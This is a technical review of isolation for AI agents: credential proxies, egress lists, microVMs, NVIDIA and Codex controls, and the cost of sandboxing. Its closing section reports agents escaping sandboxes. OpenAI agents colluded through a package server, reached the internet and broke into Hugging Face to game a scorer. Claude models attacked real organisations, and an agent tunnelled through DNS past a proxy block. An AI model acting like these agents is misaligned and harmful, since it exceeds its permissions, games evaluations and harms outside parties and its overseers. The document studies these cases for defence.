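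A proxy has to decrypt a connection to check the method and path of a request. It presents its own certificate, which the sandbox's software accepts, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service. OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents, can then allow reads and block writes on the same service. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts only connections to hosts for which it holds a credential, and it does so to protect the credential. It does not restrict what the agent sends to a permitted host.

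The agent's request contains a placeholder where the GitHub token should be. The proxy replaces it with the real token, but only for api.github.com and only in the header (a labelled field) that carries the login. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request. The signer logs the credential's name and the host, never its value. The proxy forwards the request and removes the token if it appears in GitHub's reply.

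Missing log entries could hide an attack, so Tracekit Box stops when it cannot record something important. If the signer no longer responds, the system refuses every new command and connection.

### Credentials held outside the sandbox

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a similar arrangement with 16 probes, all of which had the expected outcome. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without supplying a credential. A search of 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs often store credentials found no secret. This is good evidence that the usual locations held no secrets, but weaker evidence that the arrangement would withstand an attack on the component that holds the keys.

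Placeholders suit web services that accept a token in a header, but SSH uses the key in a calculation, so there is no header to fill in. Jin and colleagues let a broker outside the agent's process perform the SSH action. The agent receives permission for a narrow action but never receives the key. They have built a prototype and planned an evaluation but have not yet reported results.

Maiti puts the credentials in a separate container beside each agent and claims that this eliminates the whole class of credential exposure found in the company's audit. This stops an attacker from copying the keys and using them elsewhere, but he can still send requests through the proxy container that holds them. If the GitHub token there can delete every repository and the proxy permits that request, he can delete them all. Narrowing the token's permissions limits what he can do through the proxy.

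Podala Narasimha recommends giving each agent short-lived credentials issued by the cloud provider. When an agent acts for a user, it can exchange the user's token for a more limited one that names both the user and the agent. The service then allows only what both are permitted to do. Without this check, an employee who lacks access to a database could obtain its contents by asking an agent that has access.

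Keeping credentials outside the agent's environment also helps when the network controls fail. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls and adds credentials only to the calls it authorises. A tool that bypasses the gateway therefore has no credentials.

Exceptions can undo this protection. In Maiti's design, most agents are allowed to contact only a few services, but the agent that audits the others can contact all of their machines and the cloud's metadata service. If the metadata service issues credentials to that agent's machine, an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to get keys without going through the credential container.

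### Files and their way back

Files that a coding agent changes may later run outside the sandbox, like the build script in the previous section. Codex addresses this with separate rules for reading and writing. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that, by default, commands can write in the workspace but not in its `.git` and `.codex` folders. The `.git` folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically, and the `.codex` folder contains Codex's own settings. If the agent could change these folders, it could set up commands that run later without the sandbox.

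Codex commands can read most of the files that the user can read, because compilers and build tools depend on files all over the machine. OpenAI acknowledges that these can include files with API keys. The sandbox blocks network access by default, so a command cannot upload such a key directly. But Cohen and Fogel warn that anything a command prints can leave the machine, because the harness sends the command's output to the model.

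The write rules can also let an agent change code that later runs outside the sandbox. Projects keep downloaded packages in a folder that Git usually ignores, so a change there may not show up in the list of changed files. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters a code formatter in that folder. If the developer's editor runs the formatter every time she saves a file, the altered code then runs outside the sandbox.

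Tracekit Box gives the agent a copy of the project instead of the original. It builds a disk from the developer's files and leaves out the `.git` folder, the files that Git ignores and files that commonly hold credentials. The agent can read this disk but not alter it. Its changes go to an empty layer on top, and anything it writes elsewhere disappears when the microVM stops.

The developer gets the changes back as a patch, a text file that lists each difference. She can read it before applying it. Tracekit Box then does the following:

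1. It parses the patch under strict rules and checks that Git reads the patch the same way.
2. It builds the changed files in a temporary folder, where none of the developer's own Git settings or scripts can run.
3. It refuses changes to sensitive files, such as build automation, editor tasks and Git settings, unless the developer has explicitly allowed them.
4. It asks the signer about every file and writes nothing unless the signer permits them all.
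5. It checks that the developer's own files have not changed in the meantime, then writes each new version.

This procedure guarantees that the files on the developer's disk are the ones the signer approved, but not that they are safe. For each file, the signer receives the path, a hash and a few properties such as whether the agent deleted it. It can refuse a change to a build script because of the script's path, but it cannot detect a back door in ordinary source code. A person or another tool has to check for back doors. If a write fails, Tracekit Box does not undo the earlier ones, though it lists the files it has already changed.

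Generated code still has to run somewhere after review. Ghosh's example for GitHub's build service divides the work into three jobs. One runs the agent in the microVM, another runs the agent's code without any secrets, and the third has permission to change the repository but runs none of the agent's code.

### Tests of Tracekit Box

Ghosh reports a test run from 26 October 2026 on a rented machine with real microVMs. All 13 end-to-end checks passed in 28.5 seconds, including downloading the system image and starting the microVM. The microVM had no network interface, and the proxy refused a connection to the metadata service. A test server received the real credential in the permitted header, and the sandbox contained only the placeholder. When the placeholder appeared in a different header, the proxy blocked the request.

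Fifteen automated test programs using random and malformed input found nine more problems, six of them in the proxy. In the most serious, a malformed request could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the log recorded the correct site. Ghosh has fixed all nine. The problems show that a proxy that decrypts traffic and handles credentials is a large and delicate part of the trusted computing base.

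A demonstration job produced 102 signed records covering 7 commands and 39 connections. Anyone can check the records for later changes without contacting the host. The proxy refused two requests, including one that waited for approval and never received it. Commands started by other commands inside the microVM appear in the log only if they try to send something out.

Signatures also do not expose a record that was already false when it was signed. In every reported job, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of Tracekit Box on the host. The agent could not reach the signer's key, but another program under that account could have forged records. Ghosh has not measured the system's speed beyond timing the tests, and has not asked a capable agent to try to break out.

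### NVIDIA OpenShell

In September 2026, NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which includes the existing OpenShell runtime, after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of test environments. NVIDIA (2026) justifies enforcing rules outside the agent by comparison with web browsers, which became safer when they stopped trusting the code in web pages.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenShell's components. Users create agents and provide policies and credentials through a gateway, which starts a supervisor for each agent. In the sandbox, a small program called the broker starts the agent, intercepts its attempts to use the network and forwards them to the supervisor. The supervisor checks each request, adds any credential and makes the real connection. The broker also uses Landlock to limit the agent's access to files.

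The broker shares the sandbox with the agent, so an attacker who escapes his restrictions there might take over the broker. OpenShell therefore limits the whole sandbox to one network connection, the one to its supervisor. The sandbox and supervisor can run in separate containers, but those may share a host kernel. *Airlock* moves the sandbox and supervisor into separate confidential VMs.

An earlier NVIDIA document, *How OpenShell Works*, describes a supervisor that runs inside every sandbox, rather than outside as it does now, and starts the agent as a restricted process. This change may explain a disagreement about credentials. Ghosh's comparison lists OpenShell among systems that do not keep keys out of the sandbox, but NVIDIA's current product page says that the supervisor keeps real service credentials outside and inserts them only after its checks. Another NVIDIA page says that the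 key for the model stays outside, but that OpenShell puts environment variables for services such as GitHub into the sandbox. Users need to check which version they have.

OpenShell's network rules can also specify which programs may connect to each destination. An operator might let Python contact a service but block a general download tool from doing so. According to NVIDIA's documentation, operators can change network rules while the agent runs, but file rules are fixed once the sandbox is created.

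Policies of this kind become hard to read as they grow. OpenShell's policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within a limit set by the operator. If it doesn't, the prover produces an example of an action that the policy allows but that exceeds the limit. The proof covers only the permissions in the prover's model.

NVIDIA tested OpenShell against agents that tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on the agents' proposals and wrongly approved one that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy, and no agent wrote to the repository. The result supports putting a fixed check behind an AI reviewer. However, the approved proposal was malformed, so the test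 does not show whether OpenShell would have stopped a well-formed one.

The wider platform has an optional hardware monitor called Sentry, which runs on a separate processor. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* repeats NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can isolate or stop an agent within milliseconds.

### NVIDIA's list of controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team considers three controls mandatory:

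- Block network access except to known, approved destinations.
- Block writes outside the workspace.
- Block writes to agent configuration files everywhere, including in the workspace. Only the user should change these files, and only by hand.

It recommends six more:

- Block reads outside the workspace.
- Sandbox the whole development environment, including hooks, tool servers and add-ons, and run it under a separate user account where possible.
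- Use a virtual machine to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.
- Ask the user each time an action would break an isolation rule, and never treat one approval as permission for later actions.
- Inject secrets so that the agent never receives them.
- Delete or renew sandboxes regularly, so that code and secrets don't accumulate.

Codex's defaults closely match the mandatory controls, but its broad read access falls short of the first recommendation. The team also warns that users who see too many approval requests start accepting them without reading them. It therefore wants companies to set some prohibitions that no user can override, and to let the agent work freely inside the workspace, except on configuration files.

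### One takeover under four set-ups

Consider an agent that fixes bugs in a company's web shop. It has a GitHub token for all 30 of the company's repositories, a key with full control of a cloud account, and access to the developer's mailbox. Its job only requires it to propose changes to one repository, upload finished files to one storage folder and email a summary to one colleague. Assume that an attacker takes full control of the agent but cannot escape from a microVM, that each microVM holds only a copy of the project, and that the developer reviews all changes before accepting them.

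| Set-up | Reachable damage on the laptop | Reachable damage in the accounts | What the attacker keeps after the agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | All files and logins that the developer's account can reach | All repositories, the whole cloud account and the whole mailbox | Copies of the keys, and possibly a program on the laptop |
| MicroVM with all keys inside | The project copy | The same as without a sandbox | Copies of the keys |
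| MicroVM with an egress list, keys still inside | The project copy | The same, through the permitted services | Copies of any keys he sent out through a permitted service |
| MicroVM with an egress list and scoped credentials outside | The project copy | Proposals to one repository, files in one storage folder, emails to one colleague | Any data he sent out, but no keys |

The microVM protects the laptop but not the developer's accounts. With the keys and an open network, the attacker can delete repositories, run up charges for cloud machines and read her email. He may also be able to use the mailbox to reset her passwords for other services. He can keep doing all of this from his own computer until somebody revokes the keys.

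The egress list stops the attacker from sending the keys straight to his own server. But the agent needs GitHub, the cloud provider and the mail service, so all three are on the list. The attacker can misuse the accounts from inside the microVM, or email himself the keys and use them elsewhere. An egress list protects much better when the permitted services cannot publish or forward data, as with a package archive that only serves downloads.

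In the last set-up, the proxy holds credentials that cover only the agent's job. The cloud credential permits uploads to one folder and expires after an hour. If the mail service cannot restrict recipients, the proxy has to check each message's address and block any message that isn't going only to the colleague. The attacker can submit a harmful code change, replace the files in the folder or send the colleague a false summary. He cannot touch the other 29 repositories, start a cloud machine or read any email.

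Narrowing the credentials and keeping them outside the microVM both matter. If the proxy held the original, powerful keys and forwarded any request to a permitted service, the attacker could still delete all 30 repositories while the agent was running. If the narrow credentials were inside the microVM, he could copy them, but the copies would give him only the same limited access, and the cloud credential would soon expire. In this example, scoped credentials outside the sandbox prevent more damage than the egress list, although NVIDIA's team classes egress control as mandatory and secret injection as recommended.

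### Harm through permitted access

Both Ghosh and Abdollahi et al. exclude misuse of permitted services from their systems' guarantees. The proxy can confirm that a request goes to GitHub and uses an allowed method and path, but it usually can't determine whether the text in a proposed change describes a bug or contains the company's customer list. Some proxies search outgoing traffic for sensitive data, but they can miss data the attacker has encoded or paraphrased.

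A permitted service may also forward data to other sites. Tracekit Box's preset list of allowed hosts for Go programmers includes a service that fetches code from other sites on request. An agent can use those requests to send project data to a site of its choosing, and Ghosh sees no remedy except a shorter list. Several incidents in a later section involved permitted channels of this kind.

Podala Narasimha applies a rule of thumb that Willison popularised and Meta formalised. An agent can usually do serious harm only if it reads untrusted text, has access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and can communicate externally or change something. If a session lacks even one of these, a successful prompt injection does much less damage. The web-shop agent has all three, since it reads bug reports from strangers, sees private code and sends email. Splitting its work into stages, as Sandlock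 allows, would help only partly, because fixing a reported bug requires both the report and the code.

The service that receives a request can enforce its own rules. Podala Narasimha's example configuration makes Kubernetes reject any agent's attempt to delete an application or reduce its running copies to zero, even if the agent steals a token and bypasses the gateway. The rule would not stop an agent from cutting an application from fifty copies to one, which can reasonably save money when demand is low but is as harmful as stopping the application when all fifty are needed. He therefore prefers to have agents propose changes as pull requests, which people can review beforehand and reverse afterwards.

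## What isolation costs with agent workloads

Isolation adds delay when a sandbox starts and whenever the code inside uses files or the network. It also uses memory and takes work to set up. How much this matters depends on what agents do with their machines.

### The load an agent puts on a machine

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured 144 runs of coding tasks on a desktop computer with 24 cores and 128 GB of memory. In each run, Claude Code worked on a real software project inside its own container. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 in 33 runs and GLM-4.7-Flash, on a local GPU, in the other 111.

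The median run took 8.1 minutes. The model's replies took 40–45% of the time and tool calls took 13–24%. Starting the container and the agent took the remaining 31–48%, not counting the image download. Most of that start-up time was due to the container engine, Podman, which had to remap file ownership in images that averaged 3.5 GB.

While the model was generating, the container did very little but still used about 185 MB of memory. A tool call such as a test suite could raise this to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, compared with an average of 264 MB. Average processor use was below 14% of a single core.

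These bursts make memory hard to allocate. If an operator reserves 2 to 4 GB for each agent, 128 GB is enough for only 32 to 64 agents, and most of the processor capacity goes unused. If the operator reserves less, the kernel may kill the agent during a burst, and the agent loses its accumulated context. Past runs don't reliably predict future ones, either. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time.

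Research and training sessions can run much longer. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and evaluates agents. Commands there depend on files, packages and background services left by earlier commands, so the sandbox has to persist between calls. It may also have to persist when DeepSeek reassigns the GPUs running the model to other work. DSec therefore logs every command and its result, and an interrupted session can resume from this log (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

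### Where each boundary struggles

Process sandboxes start fast but make installing packages awkward, because new packages normally go into the host's own folders. Memory limits can also be crude. Sandlock terminates a program if the address space it requests exceeds the limit, even if it uses far less memory, as some healthy programs do.

Containers make package installation easy, but large images can make them slow to start. Running containers inside a container is also difficult, and an agent needs to do this if a project's tests start their own containers. It usually requires extra privileges or access to the host's container engine, and either one weakens the boundary. In a microVM, nested containers run on the guest's kernel instead of the host's.

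gVisor's slower system calls hold up compilers and package installers, which often open thousands of small files.

MicroVMs use more memory than containers because each one runs its own kernel and keeps its own cache of recently read files. Huang and colleagues note that this memory can stay occupied long after the processor goes idle. One of DeepSeek's machines can hold up to 800 microVMs or 3,200 containers, but the two kinds of sandbox run different tasks, so the fourfold gap is only a rough guide to the overhead of microVMs.

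### Measured start-up times and slowdowns

Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor and 8 GB of memory. Running a command that only prints a word took about 6 milliseconds in the sandbox, 5 more than without it. Docker took about 260 milliseconds, roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock. They also list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, but report no measurements for either.

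In a test of speed after start-up with 50 simultaneous clients, Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed rate. Sandlock slows down network messages that its supervisor has to check. A short exchange between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a model takes.

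Maiti reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20–40% to the time for sequential file reads at the healthcare company whose agents he audited. The agents wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each reply from the model, so the connection delay adds at most 1% to that wait. Maiti also considers the slower reads harmless, because the agents do not wait for files while the model is generating.

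Maiti does not explain how he measured these figures, and he calls the gVisor set-up the target of a migration, so they may not come from agents in daily use. His argument about files applies less well to coding agents. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues measured, running tests took 45–73% of the time spent on shell commands, and test suites may read many files. A fair test of gVisor for coding agents would have to time whole builds and test runs.

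### A session with 40 tool calls

The start-up figures give a rough estimate of how much time isolation adds to one session. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls, and the model and tools together take five minutes. This is close to the median run reported by Zheng and colleagues, excluding start-up time. If the agent starts *n* sandboxes and each takes *s* seconds to start, the start-ups take up *ns* / (300 + *ns*) of the session.

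| Sandbox | Time per start | Share with a new sandbox for each call | Share with one sandbox for the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 5 ms | 0.07% | Under 0.01% |
| Firecracker (listed, not measured) | 100 ms | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| gVisor (listed, not measured) | 200 ms | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| Docker, trivial command | 260 ms | 3.4% | 0.09% |
| Podman, large project image | 186 s | 96% | 38% |

The last row uses the remaining 3.1 minutes of the 8.1-minute median. With a new sandbox for each call, the session would last over two hours. This estimate is an upper bound, because the 3.1 minutes include starting the agent, and Podman may reuse some of its work when it starts the same image again. The figures also come from different machines. Even so, preparing a large project image matters far more here than the choice of boundary. Confidential VMs add boot and attestation times, which a later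 section covers.

Starting a new sandbox for each call also discards installed packages and running services, unless the operator saves and restores them. But it removes any malicious program that an attacker started during an earlier call. With one sandbox for the whole session, such a program can keep running until the session ends.

### Warm pools and snapshots

A warm pool moves start-up time to before the agent needs the sandbox:

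1. The operator starts a number of identical sandboxes in advance and leaves them idle.
2. When a session begins, the system assigns it one of them and adds the project's files.
3. The system starts a replacement in the background.
4. When the session ends, the system deletes the used sandbox.

Podala Narasimha recommends Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that offers pools of idle sandboxes, because a separate sandbox for each session is practical only if it is available quickly. But the idle sandboxes use memory, and a pool helps little if every project needs a different image.

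Some systems save more time by cleaning and reusing a sandbox instead of deleting it. DSec reuses containers for short, independent tasks such as compiling a file. It cleans up after each task only on a "best-effort" basis, so files or processes from one task could affect the next. This may be acceptable when all the tasks belong to one company, but it is poorly suited to agents that serve different customers.

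*SpecBox* (2026) describes a system that starts preparing a sandbox while the model is still writing its request. It uses the partial output to guess which tool the agent will need, and the usual order of tools to guess which one may come next. An earlier guess hides more of the start-up time but is more often wrong, and a wrong guess wastes the prepared sandbox.

Snapshots avoid repeating start-up work. The operator starts a sandbox, loads the common software, and saves its memory and disk to a file. New sandboxes start from that saved state and load each part of the memory only when they first use it. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commercial provider E2B loads memory this way. It also describes TrEnv-X, which combines reusable sandboxes with memory templates in a pool that several machines can reach over fast connections. The combination reduces start-up time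 and memory use.

Every copy of a snapshot starts with the same memory. If the original contained a password, all the copies contain it. If it contained the internal state of a random-number generator, two copies may generate the same secret keys. The operator therefore has to take the snapshot before loading any credentials and give each copy fresh randomness. If an attacker had already taken over the original, every copy is compromised too.

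### Sharing memory and processors

Memory sharing reduces duplicate data in memory across running sandboxes. When a microVM reads a file from its virtual disk, the host and the guest may each cache a copy. With hundreds of microVMs built from the same image, the host can hold hundreds of copies of the same system library. With memory sharing, all the guests read a single copy, and the host makes a private copy only when a guest tries to change it. DSec removes duplicate caches and reclaims memory that idle sandboxes don't need.

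The guests still cannot change each other's data, but sharing memory can leak information through timing. Writing to a shared page takes slightly longer because the host has to copy it first, so a program may be able to infer that another sandbox holds the same data. Operators can limit this leak by sharing only public system files, or by sharing only among one customer's sandboxes.

Oversubscription goes further by allocating the sandboxes more memory and processor time than the machine has. It works as long as most of the agents are waiting for a model. DSec has about 160 machines with roughly 30,000 cores and 250 TB of memory in total, or about 190 cores and 1.6 TB per machine. In Huang and colleagues' example session, a container may use up to four cores and 4 GB of memory. If 3,200 containers on one machine all had these limits and reached them at once, they would need 12,800 cores and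 about 13 TB.

DSec handles about three million sandboxes a day in a cluster, with up to 380,000 at the same time. It fetches parts of an image only when a sandbox needs them. In a test by Huang and colleagues, loading whole images in advance made the work take 1.7 times as long as fetching them on demand.

If too many agents become active at once, they slow each other down or run out of memory. DeepSeek limits this by dividing its machines into virtual machines and running the containers inside them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that this confines memory shortages and crashes to one virtual machine. It should also mean that an agent that escapes its container can reach only the other containers in the same virtual machine.

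AgentCgroup, which Zheng and colleagues built after their measurements, sets resource limits for each tool call instead of the whole container. The agent can state in advance how much a call is likely to need, and the kernel slows calls when memory runs short instead of killing them. In a preliminary test with several agents competing for memory, this reduced the 95th-percentile delay for high-priority work by 29%.

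### TideSand

Slowing down tool calls causes trouble when an agent's task is to measure speed. Suppose an agent tests a faster sorting program just as other workloads on the machine become busy. The program appears slow, and the agent discards a good idea. TideSand avoids this by delaying the start of a tool call until the machine has enough spare capacity to run it. The agent can't distinguish that delay from a slow reply by the model.

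1. The agent sends its requests to the model through a proxy on the host, so TideSand knows when the sandbox is idle.
2. When the reply contains a demanding tool call, such as a shell command, the proxy holds that part back. It lets simple file reads and edits through.
3. A scheduler predicts how many cores the call will need from the peaks of the sandbox's last three demanding calls. It releases the call when there is enough room.
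4. If memory use on the host passes 90%, TideSand moves most of the memory of waiting sandboxes to disk. It loads this memory back before their next tool call.
5. TideSand saves the state of a few sandboxes whose next call could overload the machine. If an overload lasts three seconds, it stops some of these calls, restores the saved state and runs the calls again later.

The scheduler fills at most 70% of the cores. It reserves a sandbox's full limit if it predicts that the call will use at least half of it. Suppose a machine has 56 cores, so the budget is 39.2. Running calls use 30 cores, and calls that have just started will soon need another 4. If an agent has a limit of 8 cores and its recent calls peaked at 5, the scheduler reserves all 8. This would bring the total to 42, so the call waits. If its recent calls had peaked at 3, the total would be 37 and the call could start immediately.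 A similar rule covers memory traffic.

Li and colleagues tested TideSand on a rented server with 64 Arm cores and 128 GB of memory. They recorded agents on three sets of tasks, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and replayed the same sessions under each scheduling policy. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as a policy that reserved each sandbox's full limit. A call counted as faithful if it took less than 10% longer than the slowest of five runs on a reserved machine. At similar throughput, the share of faithful calls was 7–44% higher under TideSand than under the other policies that share resources.

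Li and colleagues rescored identical final solutions from AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents make algorithms faster, under different policies. Simple oversubscription raised scores by an average of 77%, with a standard deviation of 278%. Under TideSand, the average change was −4%, with a standard deviation of 14%. Anyone who compares agents by the speed of their code therefore needs to know how busy the test machine was.

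The comparison with other systems is less certain because the oversubscription policy resembles DSec's but lacks its processor priorities, and Li and colleagues tested their own port of AgentCgroup. TideSand also ran containers, not microVMs, so its results don't show how well the method works with a stronger boundary.

TideSand's savings also come with weaker isolation. The proxy handles everything the agent exchanges with the model, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base. Memory that TideSand moves to disk may contain credentials, so the operator should encrypt it. If TideSand stops a call that has already sent a message, rerunning the call might send the message again. Li and colleagues also found no ready way to divide memory bandwidth between sandboxes, so a hostile agent could slow its neighbours down.

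These savings matter more as models become cheaper. Li and colleagues calculated the cost of running agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, with each model at maximum effort. Processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol and 74% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Most of that sandbox cost is for computing resources that an agent needs to run code, with or without strong isolation.

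### The effort for users

Speed was a minor complaint in the survey by Prasakis. Of the respondents, 26 ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never started. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked setting up their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. Only 4 said that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine.

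Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one, 11 knew of no good option, and 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Seven thought the sandbox built into their agent was enough, so some of these "non-users" probably had a degree of protection. Prasakis still suspects that real adoption is lower than his figure of 38%, because a third of the agent users in his sample worked in security.

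He built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to remove the most common obstacles. It makes the current folder available automatically, copies the user's Claude Code add-ons and forwards network ports to the Mac. Users can install software and save the result as a personal image for later sessions. A proxy on the Mac keeps the Claude login outside the microVM.

Some of this convenience reduces protection. The agent can delete anything in the current folder, and a hostile program inside the microVM can offer a service on the Mac through an automatically forwarded port. SideKernel can block internet access apart from the connection to Claude, but users cannot yet choose other sites to allow. SideKernel has not had a formal security review. It runs Linux, so an agent inside it cannot test native Mac applications.

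Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 features related to complaints from the survey. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the others had 12. He chose the tests and developed one of the products. The tests record whether a feature exists, not how quickly people learn to use it.

Answering approval requests also takes effort. NVIDIA's warning about users who approve without reading applies to any sandbox with frequent requests. SideKernel doesn't need approval for work in the current folder, but it does to bring in a file from elsewhere or restore internet access. This should mean fewer requests, though Prasakis did not measure how carefully people read them.

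Using a GPU can mean accepting weaker isolation. A virtual machine normally needs control of the whole GPU to use it at full speed, an arrangement called passthrough. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, describes a prototype sandbox for a developer's laptop that runs agents in a virtual machine by default. He found passthrough too cumbersome and moved GPU work to containers, although he considers them easier to escape. The container gets access to the GPU for one session, and an attacker who compromises the GPU's driver can escape the container.

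He considered gVisor and virtual machines as alternatives, but gVisor's GPU support is experimental and lags behind new driver versions, and his laptop's GPU cannot be divided among virtual machines. DeepSeek also runs short GPU tasks in containers, some of which share a GPU. Code that needs a GPU may therefore get a weaker sandbox than code that doesn't, even when it is no more trustworthy.

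## How isolation has held in tests and incidents

Researchers have tested whether models can escape a sandbox. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes SandboxEscapeBench (2026), in which the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed models in containers inside a virtual machine. The models escaped in scenarios with common configuration errors but in none that required an attack on the kernel. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a test in which one of the firm's testers told OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape an ordinary virtual machine on his Linux workstation. By his count it succeeded three times, although he updated the software between attempts.

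Several AI companies have also had unplanned escapes. These incidents are less controlled than the tests, but they show how long people took to notice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the intended boundary was a separate container for each agent, without direct internet access, and a network that OpenAI controlled separately from the container. The agents had no approved way to contact one another.

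The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package server inside its research network. Artifactory could connect to the internet to fetch packages, and many agents logged in with the same credential. This one service therefore linked the sandboxes to each other and, indirectly, to the internet.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages on Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights on the server, and their traffic brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential, blocked the known flaws and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through Artifactory again minutes after midnight on 8 July.

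Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could fool it. The three spent six days at OpenAI and relied for much of the reading on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the three report no unexplained redactions that mattered to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated and repaired the failure, so the evidence for that is OpenAI's own account.

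The agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 workers of Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

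An internal team at OpenAI had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand what the message board meant. The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

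OpenAI then removed Artifactory from the research environment and required a microVM for every workload there. It now restricts the network at two independent levels, the sandbox and the cluster. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds a requirement that automated monitors check the written reasoning of OpenAI's more capable models during all training and evaluation with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

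OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch something unfamiliar.

### Evaluations with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the environment. The models therefore did not have to break any barrier to reach the internet.

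In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real, but continued. Describing the environment to a model does not restrict it, and a false description can lead it to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

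Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking all internet access before the evaluations, or monitoring the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic found them on 23 and 24 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic calls its case closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, and contrasts it with OpenAI's. The contrast is fair with respect to the isolation boundary, since Claude used an open path while OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws. But Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because OpenAI is a competitor.

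Agents can also cause trouble when they are deliberately given internet access. OpenAI describes an AISI test in which agents had open internet access but no explicit rules for using it. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside network providers. AISI says the missing rules may have contributed to this behavior.

### Name lookups in September

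OpenAI had strengthened its controls by the time of its next reported incident, on 20 September. An agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's account. The web proxy blocked the agent's direct request to a public chatbot, but the environment's name-lookup (DNS) server could still reach the internet. The agent used that server to get an answer from the chatbot, then sent the chatbot 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

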